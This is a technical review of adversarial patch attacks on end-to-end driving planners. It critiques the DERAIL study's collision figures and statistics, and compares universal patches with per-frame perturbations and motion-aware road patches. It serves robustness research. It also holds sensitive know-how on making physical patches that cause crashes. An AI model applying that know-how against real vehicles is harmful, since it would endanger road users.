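The table gives the averages over the larger set. All figures except the driving score are percentages of scenes. "Too close" means the car failed the time-to-collision check.

| Planner | Patch | Driving score | Collision | Too close | Off the road | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | None | 0.91 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| | Random | 0.90 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
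| | Optimised | 0.79 | 13.6 | 22.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GTRS-DP | None | 0.80 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| | Random | 0.81 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| | Optimised | 0.78 | 10.7 | 10.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| GTRS-Aug | None | 0.93 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | Random | 0.93 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| | Optimised | 0.86 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| GTRS-Dense | None | 0.91 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| | Random | 0.91 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
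| | Optimised | 0.88 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The optimised patches raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate about tenfold. The car also came too close to another vehicle without hitting it in roughly 9% of scenes, up from about 4% without a patch. GTRS-Aug's collision rate more than tripled. GTRS-Dense's rate quadrupled, but it started so low that the car still avoided a collision in 97% of scenes. GTRS-DP, which already drove poorly without a patch, hardly got worse.

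The patches caused collisions but seldom made cars leave the road. No planner went off the road in more than 2.1% of scenes, and DiffusionDrive did so less often with a patch than without one. DERAIL's boundary push term therefore seems to have had little effect, possibly because scenes that favoured a swerve to the left cancelled out those that favoured one to the right. Another reason may be that a patch on a nearby vehicle mainly affects how the planner responds to that vehicle.

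The collision rate doesn't measure severity. A slow bump in a queue and a crash at 50 km/h both count as one collision, and the paper gives no impact speeds. The patched vehicle was 5 to 10 metres away, and city traffic that closely spaced is often slow or stopped, so many of the extra collisions may have happened at low speed.

Averaging over logs also gives each log the same weight, however few usable scenes it has. One extra collision raises the rate by 25 percentage points in a log with four scenes, but by only 5 in a log with twenty. A handful of logs with few usable scenes could therefore account for a good part of an average. The paper doesn't report error bars or results for each log, so readers can't check whether this happened.

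### What the random patch rules out

The random patch is a control for the effect of covering part of the vehicle, perhaps including its brake lights. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate by 0.9 percentage points, whereas the optimised patches raised it by 12.3 points. The random patch changed the other three planners' collision rates by at most 0.1 points. Nearly all the extra collisions are therefore due to the optimised patches' appearance rather than to their covering part of the vehicle.

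The random-patch control doesn't show that the planners are reacting to a specifically adversarial pattern. A random patch is fine, multicoloured noise, much of which probably blurs into a nearly plain grey when the software shrinks the picture, while optimisation can produce large, bold shapes that survive the shrinking. An ordinary advertisement or a patch of big random blotches would be a fairer comparison, because it would show how much harm any conspicuous picture does in the same place.

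Random patches can also differ from one another. In *DRIFT* (2026), a study of patches against robot arms, random patches succeeded against one robot model between 0.3% and 8.8% of the time across four sets of tasks. In the set with the highest rate, the spread in results was 7 percentage points, so a single random patch might have given a misleading result.

### The single log

Bouzidi and colleagues also report one log separately, which they call representative. All its collision rates are multiples of one twelfth, and so are the rates for coming too close. Each scene either passes or fails the time-to-collision check, so a rate of 8.33% requires twelve scenes or a multiple of twelve. The paper doesn't state the number. If it is twelve, the percentages correspond to these counts:

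| Planner | Collisions without a patch | With a random patch | With the optimised patch | Driving score in the same three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 2 (16.7%) | 3 (25.0%) | 4 (33.3%) | 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 |
| GTRS-DP | 1 (8.3%) | 1 (8.3%) | 3 (25.0%) | 0.84, 0.87, 0.71 |
| GTRS-Aug | 2 (16.7%) | 2 (16.7%) | 3 (25.0%) | 0.82, 0.82, 0.74 |
| GTRS-Dense | 1 (8.3%) | 1 (8.3%) | 4 (33.3%) | 0.85, 0.85, 0.62 |

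The optimised patches caused more collisions than the random ones on every planner, but the differences are tiny. On DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug, the difference is one scene. The largest is three extra collisions, on GTRS-Dense, which could be due to chance, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

The paper's text doesn't always match its table. According to the text, random patches left collision rates unchanged on all four planners, but in the table DiffusionDrive's rate rose from 16.7% to 25.0%, half the increase that the optimised patch caused. The text gives GTRS-Dense's collision rate without a patch as 16.7%, but the table gives 8.3%. The text also names DiffusionDrive as the planner whose score fell most, but the table shows a fall of 18.5% for DiffusionDrive and 26.2% for GTRS-Dense.

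The log isn't representative either. Without any patch, DiffusionDrive's collision rate in it was about thirteen times its average over all the logs, and GTRS-Dense's was about twelve times. GTRS-Aug lost the least in the single log, but over all the logs it lost 7.4% of its score, more than twice as much as GTRS-DP or GTRS-Dense. The larger test therefore doesn't support Bouzidi and colleagues' suggestion that GTRS-Aug's training on altered images partly protects it from patches.

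### What the attack success rate counts

Bouzidi and colleagues count any fall in score as a successful attack. Their success rate in the single log is always either 0% or 100%, which suggests that they compared the log's average score with and without the patch. With GTRS-Aug, the random patch lowered the score by only 0.01%, yet its success rate was 100%. The researchers call this result spurious, but their other success rates follow the same rule.

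In the larger test, each of the 67 logs apparently counted as one case. The table below converts the success rates into numbers of logs and compares them with a stricter measure, the share of scenes in which the optimised patch caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The paper doesn't report that share, but its collision rates set limits on it. The share can't be smaller than the rise in the collision rate, or larger than the whole collision rate with the patch. (These limits assume that every collision counts in full, although hitting a static object counts as half.)

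| Planner | Logs where the score fell, random patch | Logs where the score fell, optimised patch | Scenes with a new collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 30 of 67 (45%) | 46 of 67 (69%) | 12.3% to 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 37 of 67 (55%) | 41 of 67 (61%) | 1.3% to 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 32 of 67 (48%) | 34 of 67 (51%) | 6.5% to 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 28 of 67 (42%) | 35 of 67 (52%) | 2.2% to 2.9% |

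A patch that slightly disturbs the planned path, with no tendency to make it better or worse, will lower the score in about half of the logs. In 67 coin tosses, the number of heads falls between 26 and 41 about 95% of the time. All four random patches and three of the four optimised ones are within that range, and only the DiffusionDrive result is outside it. The comparison is rough, because a log whose score doesn't change counts as a failure, but it shows that a success rate of 50% or 60% is little evidence that a patch works.

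The measure also doesn't reflect how much harm a patch does, because it counts all falls in score equally, whatever their size. On GTRS-Aug, the optimised patches lowered the score in only two more logs than the random ones did, yet the collision rate was 9.1% with the optimised patches and 2.6% with the random ones. The optimised patches must have done much more damage in the logs where they worked.

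GTRS-DP's collision rate rose by only 1.3 points, but the patches could have caused new collisions in a much larger share of scenes if they also prevented collisions in others. This might happen if a patch makes the car brake in one scene and speed up in another. Checking this would require comparing the same scenes with and without the patch, and counting new and prevented collisions separately.

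Success rates are more informative when reported at several thresholds. Zhang and colleagues counted the frames in which their whole-image pattern changed the steering by more than 3.5, 14, 21 and 28 degrees in the intended direction. On one simulated driving model, the share fell from 96% at the lowest threshold to 45% at the highest. The corresponding shares for a simple one-step attack were 4% and 0%. On the model tested with real footage, the whole-image pattern's shares were 34% and 5%, so it disturbed the steering fairly often but seldom by much. For a planner, the equivalent measure would be the share of scenes whose score falls by at least 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

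### Testing on the scenes used for training

The most serious limit on these results is that Bouzidi and colleagues scored each patch on the scenes they had used to make it. The averages over 67 logs therefore cover 67 different patches for each planner, none of which was tested on a new street.

Any method that fits many adjustable numbers to a few examples can overfit, meaning it picks up details that don't recur elsewhere. Even in the shrunken version that reaches the planner, a patch has far more colour values than a log has scenes, and successive scenes resemble one another. If the car spends most of a log behind the same white van, the optimisation may produce colours that work only next to white paint in that day's light.

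Lu and colleagues examined robot patches made with an earlier method and found textures that closely resembled the gripper of the robot under attack. They took this as evidence of overfitting to particular objects, which makes a patch less likely to work on another robot or in another setting. Zhang and colleagues optimised and scored each of their driving patterns on a single clip of 15 to 66 frames, so these patterns have the same limit as the DERAIL patches.

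The optimised patches often failed even on the scenes they were trained on, where the attacker should have an advantage. They didn't lower the average score in 21 of the 67 logs for DiffusionDrive, 26 for GTRS-DP, 33 for GTRS-Aug and 32 for GTRS-Dense. A patch that fails on its own log could still work on another, but there is no particular reason to expect it to.

The choice of scenes favours the attacker too. Bouzidi and colleagues kept only scenes with a suitable vehicle close ahead. This makes sense for measuring what a clearly visible patch can do, but the resulting rates don't apply to driving in general. Suppose one scene in five has such a vehicle and the patch does nothing in the others. DiffusionDrive's collision rate would then rise by about 2.5 percentage points across all scenes, not 12.3, even if every suitable vehicle carried a patch.

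### What a held-out test would look like

In a held-out test, researchers set some recordings aside, optimise the patch on the rest, and then score it unchanged on the ones they set aside. If they also score it on the training recordings, the difference between the two results measures the overfitting. To choose among several versions of a patch, they need a third set of recordings, because choosing by test results would favour versions that happen to suit the test.

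Bouzidi and colleagues divided the benchmark's 136 logs alphabetically and used the first half, so the second half could serve as the test set. The log names begin with the recording date, so the second half should come almost entirely from other days. A harder test would set aside a whole city. The recordings come from Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and cars drive on the left in Singapore.

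Researchers could get some evidence from the existing patches by scoring each of a planner's 67 patches on the 66 logs not used to make it. If the collision rates stayed near the published ones, the patches would be universal in a much stronger sense. If the rates dropped to those of the random patches, the published results would reflect tuning to particular drives.

Scenes from the same recording session are too alike to count as independent, so the error bars should reflect how much results vary between sessions. Repeating the runs from different starting colours would also help. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026), which trains planners rather than attacking them, reports the mean and standard deviation of its main results over five random seeds.

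That paper also points out a weakness in the benchmark's standard test scenes, which all begin from positions a human driver reached while driving normally. The second version of NAVSIM adds artificial camera views from positions off the driver's path. A held-out test with those views could also check whether a patch still works after the car has drifted from the recorded route.

Researchers have tested patches against pedestrian detectors on held-out scenes. In the MotionPatch study, Wang and colleagues optimised a clothing pattern in digital reconstructions of 70 recorded street scenes, then tested it in 18 others from the same dataset and in ten from each of two datasets recorded with different cameras. The table shows how often the pattern and an older method, T-SEA, worked against one detector.

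| Test scenes | MotionPatch | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|
| 18 new scenes from the Waymo dataset | 85% | 38% |
| 10 scenes from nuScenes | 97% | 5% |
| 10 scenes from Argoverse 2 | 60% | 27% |

A fixed pattern can evidently work in streets that weren't used to make it. But T-SEA's success rate fell from 38% to 5% between two datasets, so results on one dataset are a poor guide to results on another. The test is also less strict than it looks. The paper describes one group of 14 digital pedestrians and doesn't mention reserving any of them for the test, so the pattern may have been tested on the same pedestrians used to make it.

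These results are weak evidence about planners, because hiding a pedestrian from a detector is the same task in every scene, whereas the movement that causes a crash depends on the road and the traffic. The closest equivalent for driving systems is the work of Wong and colleagues, who tested their patches on new simulated drives, but through the same places they had used to make the patches. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a universal patch on an end-to-end planner using held-out logs.

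## Why a universal patch does less damage than per-frame pixel changes

On DiffusionDrive, per-frame pixel changes raised the collision rate from 1.0% to 38.4%, while universal patches raised it from 1.3% to 13.6%. Bouzidi and colleagues expected this gap because one patch has to work in many different scenes and can't adapt to any of them, which they call a much harder optimisation problem.

On most measures, a universal patch does less damage than per-frame pixel changes mainly because it can change less of the image. The paper attributes the gap to the patch using the same pattern in every frame. This can also limit the damage, since a shared pattern can't beat the best separate ones.

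### The best shared pattern

Let Hₙ(δ) be the harm that pattern δ does in scene n, and let P be the set of patterns the attacker may use. Suppose the attacker finds the best pattern δₙ* for each scene separately. No pattern in P does more harm in scene n than δₙ*, so for any single pattern δ,

Hₙ(δ) ≤ Hₙ(δₙ*) for every n

Averaging over N scenes preserves the inequality. Since it holds for every δ in P, it also holds for the best shared pattern:

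max over δ: (1/N)·Σ Hₙ(δ) ≤ (1/N)·Σ Hₙ(δₙ*)

The two sides are equal only if one pattern is the best possible in every scene. The proof holds for any planner, as long as both sides use the same scenes, the same measure of harm and the same set P.

A two-pixel image shows why a universal patch does less damage. In scene A, brightening the first pixel by one unit increases the harm by 1, and brightening the second increases it by 0.5. In scene B, brightening the first pixel by one unit reduces the harm by 0.8, and brightening the second increases it by 0.6. Each pixel can change by at most one unit in either direction.

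| Change to the two pixels | Gain in scene A | Gain in scene B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: (1, 1) in A and (−1, 1) in B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.45 |
| Shared: (1, 1) | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.65 |
| Shared: (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Shared: (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 1.4 | 0.45 |

The average gradient is (0.1, 0.55), so no shared pattern can gain more than 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.65 on average. The entire shortfall relative to separate patterns comes from the first pixel, where the two scenes' gradients have opposite signs. With more scenes, such conflicts can reduce the gain far more. If 30 scenes had equally large gradients at every pixel but unrelated signs, the best shared pattern would keep only about 14% of the separate patterns' gain.

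A smaller gain can do as much damage as a larger one, because the planner changes its choice only when the gain is enough to overcome the decision margin. Suppose a gain of 0.4 is enough to make it choose a dangerous path in either scene. The separate patterns then succeed easily in both scenes. The shared pattern (0, 1) also succeeds in both, although its average gain is 38% of theirs. The pattern (1, 1) has a higher average gain than (0, 1) but succeeds only in scene A.

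### Searches that miss the optimum

The inequality applies to the best patterns that exist, which a real search may not find. A shared pattern can then come out ahead of separate ones, as it did when Zhang and colleagues compared a universal pattern with an attack that computed a new pattern for every image. Both attacks used the same loss, with equal weights on steering and speed, and the same cap on pixel changes. These are the average errors they caused in the intended direction:

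| Driving model | Steering, per image | Steering, universal | Speed, per image | Speed, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 16.6° | 22.2° | 18.9 km/h | 21.9 km/h |
| CILR | 13.3° | 22.6° | 15.0 km/h | 17.4 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 2.7° | 3.1° | 1.5 km/h | 1.1 km/h |

The inequality applies only to the combined loss, so average steering and speed errors could violate it even if both searches were perfect. But the universal pattern caused larger errors of both kinds in two of the three models, most likely because the per-image search stopped well short of its optimum. Zhang and colleagues ran the per-image attack with the settings published for its original task, misleading an object detector, whereas their own universal search made many passes through each clip.

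Optical-flow networks, which estimate how far each point in a scene moves between two video frames, provide a cleaner case. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) tried to make five such networks estimate no movement in driving scenes. One version of its universal attack added the same pattern to both frames of a pair, and another allowed a different pattern for each frame. The second version can't have a worse optimum, because the attacker can choose two identical patterns. Yet the single pattern came closer to the target on all five networks, even though the test used the same images as the optimisation, so the two-pattern search must have missed better solutions.

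Universal patterns also tend to require more searching. *Just One Moment* (2020), a study of attacks on networks that recognise actions in videos, found that universal perturbations needed more iterations and larger pixel changes than those made for a single video.

Neither attack on the planners seems to have reached its optimum. When Bouzidi and colleagues gave the per-frame search ten times as many steps, GTRS-Aug's collision rate rose from 31.7% to 60.8%. The patches normally received one update per pass through a log, based on randomly transformed views. Some of the gap between 38.4% and 13.6% may therefore reflect how well each attack was optimized, but the experiments don't show how much.

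### Separating the fixed pattern from the small region

A universal perturbation, the same faint pattern added to the whole front-camera image in every frame, helps separate the causes. Bouzidi and colleagues tested one on each planner. The table shows how much each attack lowered the driving score, as a percentage of the score without an attack.

| Planner | Per-frame perturbation | Universal perturbation | Universal patch |
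|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 57.8 | 41.9 | 13.4 |
| GTRS-DP | 73.8 | 75.6 | 2.9 |
| GTRS-Aug | 65.1 | 50.8 | 7.4 |
| GTRS-Dense | 46.6 | 28.1 | 3.3 |

On DiffusionDrive, using one fixed pattern for every scene reduced the attack's damage to the driving score by 16 percentage points, and confining the pattern to a patch reduced it by another 28. The corresponding reductions were 14 and 43 points on GTRS-Aug, and 19 and 25 on GTRS-Dense. On GTRS-DP, fixing the pattern did not reduce the damage, but confining it to a patch removed nearly all of it. The need to work across many scenes therefore explains less of the gap in driving scores than the restriction to a patch.

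The collision rate follows the same pattern on three of the planners but not on GTRS-Dense. The next table shows its increase in percentage points.

| Planner | Per-frame perturbation | Universal perturbation | Universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 43.4 | 33.9 | 12.3 |
| GTRS-DP | 39.3 | 30.0 | 1.3 |
| GTRS-Aug | 30.9 | 22.2 | 6.5 |
| GTRS-Dense | 26.2 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

On GTRS-Dense, most of the extra collisions disappeared when the pattern had to stay fixed. The universal perturbation still lowered this planner's score by 28%, partly by making the ride uncomfortable in 38% of scenes and presumably also by reducing progress. But it seldom made GTRS-Dense hit anything, so the authors' explanation fits the planner's collisions well.

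Cancellation between left and right swerves can't fully explain why patches rarely make cars leave the road. The universal perturbation is also a single fixed pattern, yet it sent GTRS-DP off the road in 69% of scenes and GTRS-Aug in 34%. Cancellation may matter more for DiffusionDrive, where the off-road rate was 26% with per-frame changes and 8% with the universal perturbation.

The patch was tested on 67 logs, a different set from the one used to compare the two whole-picture attacks. That set probably had ten logs, since the success rates are all multiples of 10%. Its scenes were harder for some planners even without an attack. For example, GTRS-Dense without an attack caused collisions in 11.1% of those scenes, compared with 0.7% of the scenes in the patch test.

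This mismatch probably doesn't overturn the result for driving scores. Bouzidi and colleagues also ran the per-frame attack on a larger set of logs, and the score drops differed from those in the table by 2 to 8 points. The universal perturbation and the patch differ by at least 25 points. The patch was also tested only on scenes with a suitable vehicle close ahead, which gave it an advantage.

Each patch had to work in only one log. Bouzidi and colleagues say they optimised the universal perturbations over "multiple driving scenarios", but it isn't clear how many scenes each perturbation had to work in. If the scenarios came from several logs, the perturbations had a harder task than the patches and still did more damage.

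### The reversal on GTRS-DP

The universal perturbation lowered GTRS-DP's score slightly more than the per-frame perturbations did. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that this planner's features contain a harmful direction that works better across frames than individually optimised ones. Such a direction could explain why the universal perturbation did as much damage as the per-frame ones, but not why it did more, because the per-frame search could have used the same pattern in every frame.

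A simpler explanation is that the attacks maximise DERAIL's objective rather than the damage to the driving score. A path that runs ten metres off the road gives a higher objective value than one that runs two metres off, but the driving score is zero in both cases. The per-frame perturbations could therefore have reached a higher objective value than the patch while doing less damage to the driving score.

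The universal perturbation caused more road departures than the per-frame perturbations (69% of scenes against 52%) but fewer collisions (45% against 54%), so the reversal doesn't extend to collisions.

The search may have contributed too. To save memory, Bouzidi and colleagues computed the pixel changes on a simplified version of GTRS-DP that used only a few of its usual 100 proposals and fewer denoising steps. A pattern tuned to one frame may exploit quirks of the simplified planner that the full planner lacks, while one averaged over many frames should depend on them less.

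Finally, the difference is only 1.8 percentage points over about ten logs, with no error bars. It could easily be due to chance.

### Why one pattern can work in many scenes

The universal perturbation's score drop was 72% of the per-frame drop on DiffusionDrive, 78% on GTRS-Aug and 60% on GTRS-Dense. These percentages would probably have been much lower if the scenes' gradients had been unrelated. Work on image classifiers suggests a universal perturbation can retain this much of the effect because the changes that harm different images often point in related directions.

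Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change that altered the classifier's label for each of many photographs. The direction of this change is perpendicular to the decision boundary, which separates inputs with different labels. If the directions for different photographs were unrelated, a universal pattern would have to be about as large as random noise that fools the network, which is at least ten times the size of the patterns they found.

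Most of the directions instead lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random pattern from a 100-dimensional subspace and added it to photographs they hadn't used to find the subspace. It changed about 38% of the labels. A random pattern of the same size drawn from all possible directions changed 10%, and their optimised universal pattern changed 85%.

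A rough calculation shows why moderate agreement is enough. Suppose N scenes have gradients of equal length, the average cosine between pairs of them is c, and the attacker can use any pattern up to a given Euclidean length. The best shared pattern then keeps this fraction of the separate patterns' gain:

√( (1 + (N − 1)·c) / N )

As the number of scenes grows, the fraction of the gain that the attacker keeps approaches √c, where c is the average cosine between scenes. If c is 0.25, the attacker keeps about half the gain. Nobody appears to have published this cosine for the four planners. Bouzidi and colleagues measured alignment with a collision objective, not between scenes.

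*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) showed two ways a classifier can be vulnerable to a universal pattern. If its decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the images, it is vulnerable when the shortest directions across them are related from image to image. If the boundaries are curved, very small universal patterns can exist because many images share directions in which the boundary curves positively. The paper found such shared directions in deep networks.

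*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that when a universal pattern was added to an image, the classifier's output depended mainly on the pattern, and the image behaved like noise. Perturbations made for a single image didn't dominate the output. A planner could conceivably have a similar weakness, such as visual features that raise the scores of fast, straight paths on almost any road. DERAIL's forward aggression term would favour a pattern that triggers such features.

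Harmful directions aren't always the same for different inputs, though. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found a shared direction in ordinary networks that recognise handwritten digits, but not in networks trained on adversarial examples. *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (2019) attributes the weakness of universal perturbations to the directions that work for different videos cancelling each other out.

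Against optical flow networks, universal patterns are far less effective than patterns made for each pair of frames. Without an attack, the estimates of one network, RAFT, were on average 32.4 pixels from the attacker's target of no movement. Patterns made for each pair of frames reduced this distance to 3.8 pixels, but universal patterns of the same size reduced it only to 28.9. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) also found that universal perturbations had little effect on such networks. The moderate loss of effectiveness measured on planners is therefore specific to those planners and that attack, not a general property of universal patterns.

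### What the move to a patch changes

The most obvious difference is that a patch on a vehicle 5 to 10 metres away fills only roughly 1% to 3% of the front camera image, and the attacker can't alter the rest. But the patch can be any colour, whereas the whole-image attacks could change each pixel value by at most about 3% of the full range.

How well the patch's stronger colours make up for its smaller area depends on how we measure the size of a change. If the patch changes the pixels it covers by half the full range on average, its total change over the picture is between a sixth and a half of the most the faint pattern can make. By Euclidean length, which gives large changes more weight, the patch's change is 1.6 to 2.8 times as large as the faint pattern's. The inequality for shared patterns doesn't apply to this step, because the two attacks choose from different sets and neither set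 contains the other.

If every pixel mattered equally and harm grew in proportion to each change, the total change across all pixels would determine the harm, and the patch would be weaker. But pixels on the vehicle ahead probably matter more than pixels of sky, and larger changes may bring diminishing returns. When Bouzidi and colleagues quadrupled the limit on per-frame changes, GTRS-Aug's collision rate rose only from 50.6% to 54.4%.

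The patch also has to work under more variation. A universal perturbation changes the same pixels in the same way in every frame, whereas a patch appears at a different place and size in each scene, and the random transformations during optimisation add to this. So part of the patch's weaker effect comes from having to work across different views, and the authors' explanation deserves more weight than the comparison of scores suggests.

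The decision margin may then magnify the loss of strength. A whole-picture pattern that loses a third of its strength may still exceed the margin in most scenes, while a patch that starts out weaker may fall just short in most of them and leave the driving score almost unchanged.

Two studies in other fields found a similar loss. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* used driving images to compare its universal whole-picture patterns with universal patches from an older attack. The patterns changed the networks' motion estimates 1.6 to 4.6 times as much as the patches did. The paper treats the two attacks as similar in how much they alter each frame, but their objectives also differed.

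Chen and colleagues tested all three kinds of attack on the same simulated robots, using the denoising loss for each. The table shows the percentage success rates of robots with a transformer network, so a lower rate means a stronger attack.

| Task | No attack | New pattern for each image | Fixed pattern, whole image | Fixed patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 92 | 2 | 10 | 44 | 94 |
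| Lifting a block | 100 | 62 | 80 | 82 | 90 |
| Fitting a nut on a peg | 92 | 0 | 4 | 34 | 54 |
| Hanging a tool | 86 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

Fixing the pattern reduced the attack's effect by 8 percentage points in the can task and 4 in the nut task, and moving to a patch reduced it by another 34 and 30 points. In the block task, fixing the pattern accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The tool task provides little evidence about optimised patterns, because a random patch was almost as harmful as an optimised one. Each rate comes from 50 trials, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

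A small patch with fixed colours can still work across very different scenes, at least against networks that label each pixel of a street picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) attacked such networks, and its patches remained effective on new images from other cities, under different lighting and from different angles. The paper credits expectation over transformations for this.

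### The missing test

Bouzidi and colleagues tested three of the four possible combinations, leaving out a patch optimised separately for each frame. Without that test, one can't tell how much less damage a patch does because it is universal, since the reduction measured for changes to the whole picture may not be the same for changes to a small part of it.

The two-pixel example shows how much the cost can vary. Suppose the attacker can change only one of the two pixels.

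| Pixels the attacker can change | Average gain, separate patterns | Average gain, best shared pattern | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.45 | 0.65 | 45% |
| Only the first | 0.90 | 0.10 | 11% |
| Only the second | 0.55 | 0.55 | 100% |

Using the same patch in every frame removes almost all of the damage if the patch covers only the first pixel, but none if it covers only the second. A real patch could resemble either case. Hiding the vehicle ahead from the planner might require similar colours in every scene, so a shared patch would do nearly as much damage as separate ones. But Zhou and colleagues had to reconcile conflicting colours between frames of a single drive past a billboard, so sharing can also reduce the damage considerably.

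Patel and colleagues tested roadside screens on a different kind of driving model, with mixed results. A single still image was enough for one manoeuvre but not for the other.

On DiffusionDrive, the universal patches lowered the score by 13%. If patches optimised for each frame lowered it by about 15% on the same scenes, the patch's small area would be the main limit on the damage, and an attacker would gain little by adapting the patch to each scene. If per-frame patches lowered it by 50%, the paper's claim that the main difficulty is making one patch work across many scenes would be largely right.

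## From a wrong trajectory to a wrong manoeuvre

The collision rates for universal patches come from NAVSIM, where a simulated car follows one planned trajectory for four seconds. A real car would replan many times in that period as it received new camera images. *BLUE* points out that NAVSIM doesn't model errors that compound from one plan to the next. NAVSIM also doesn't model recovery from a bad plan, so the published rates could be too low or too high for a car that keeps replanning.

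### What the controller does with a bad plan

The trajectory that reaches the controller may not be drivable. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the nuPlan driving benchmark, which does not require drivable trajectories and relies on the controller to keep the motion realistic. The controller computes commands that follow the path closely, then applies them to a bicycle model, a simplified car with one front and one rear wheel. If the plan jumps two metres sideways, the simulated car can only curve towards the new path.

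Many agents in driving simulators use a PID controller, which computes a steering command from the aim angle e, the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the planned waypoints:

command = K₁·e + K₂·(sum of recent errors) + K₃·(change in e)

The three constants set how strongly the controller reacts to the current error, to errors that persist, and to sudden changes. Because the controller adds up past errors, it may keep turning right for a while after the waypoints straighten if it has been turning right.

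Cars also limit how fast the steering can change. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a commercial system that allows a change of 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. If an attack on one camera frame produces a steering command of 90 degrees, the steering angle changes by only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives. At 72 km/h, that moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. A steering attack therefore has to work in many consecutive frames.

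Meanwhile, the planner may be steering back. As a simple model, let y be the car's distance from the lane centre, b the sideways speed that the patch causes, and k the strength of the planner's correction:

dy/dt = b − k·y, so y(t) = (b/k)·(1 − e^(−kt)) if the car starts at the centre

In this solution, e is the mathematical constant, not the aim angle. With b = 0.5 metres per second and k = 0.5 per second, the car drifts 0.39 metres in the first second but never more than 1 metre in total. If the patch also stops the planner from detecting that the car has left the centre, k is zero and the car drifts 1.5 metres in three seconds and keeps drifting. Whether the planner can still correct itself therefore matters as much as how far the patch bends any one trajectory.

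Good frames between bad ones don't always prevent a crash. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) blurred the camera images of two simulated driving agents at fixed intervals. When they blurred one time step in eleven, slightly less than twice a second, the Transfuser agent's driving score fell from 100 to 36. Under their scoring rules, this equals the penalty for two collisions with other vehicles. Interfuser, which has a safety controller, scored 70, which equals the penalty for running one red light.

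Blur affects the whole image, so it is a poor substitute for a patch. The results also come from a single route and vary a lot. Interfuser scored only 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, yet it scored 100 in some attacked runs.

### How a patch changes its own later appearance

Once a patch affects the car's movement, it also affects the camera's next view of the patch. In symbols, with xₜ for the camera image, sₜ for the car's position, heading and speed, f for the planner and C for the controller:

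sₜ₊₁ = M( sₜ, C(f(xₜ)) ), and xₜ₊₁ = I( sₜ₊₁, p )

M is the car's motion, and I is the image the camera records from the new position with patch p in the scene. The patch therefore influences the next image through both its colours and the car's position.

Some effects may sustain themselves, because the car's response changes its view of the patch. A car that stops in front of a patch keeps seeing it from the same place, while one that turns away may lose sight of it. If the patch is on the vehicle ahead, speeding up makes it larger in the image, and braking makes it smaller as the other vehicle pulls away. Recorded images can't reproduce these changes because they all show the view from the path the human driver took.

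Sato and colleagues included these changes when they optimised a road patch disguised as dirt. The patch targeted lane centring in OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software. A network detects the lane lines and conventional software steers along the middle of the lane, so the system isn't an end-to-end planner. They used a bicycle model to calculate where the car would go with the current patch, then shifted and rotated the recorded road images to match. They simulated the drive again after each change to the patch.

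They compared this with expectation over transformations applied to a single frame, which varied the car's position and angle at random but ignored how one frame leads to the next. A third method painted straight white lines. They tested each of 40 recorded clips with one attack to the left and one to the right, giving 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time.

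| Method | 12 m patch | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling the car's motion | 66.25% | 82.5% | 90.75% | 100% |
| Single frame with random transformations | 0% | 8.75% | 21.25% | 50% |
| Painted straight lines | 2.5% | 13.75% | 31.25% | 53.75% |

(With 80 scenarios, 90.75% isn't a possible result, so it is probably a misprint for 90% or 91.25%.)

Modelling the motion helped most with short patches, where the single-frame method failed completely. But the method that models motion also uses a whole sequence of frames instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra frames. Testing a patch optimised over many recorded frames without a motion model would separate the two effects. The DERAIL patches are closer to that case, because Bouzidi and colleagues averaged over all the scenes of a log but never let the car leave the recorded path.

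The scoring also favoured the motion-model patches, because the same motion model generated the test drives. Two further tests reduce this concern. The attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time when the car was, on average, a metre away from its predicted positions. In a separate driving simulator, OpenPilot hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. But those patches were 5.4 metres wide and 70 metres long, so the result is weak evidence about a patch on the back of a van.

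### Three agents in the CARLA simulator

Complete driving agents often include rules that can override the network. In November 2025, Wong and colleagues tested whether patches could still cause wrong manoeuvres in such agents. They took three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in the CARLA simulator, and left their code unchanged. They made patches for two places in one simulated town, a straight road and a right turn. All three agents drove through both places without an infraction when no patch was present.

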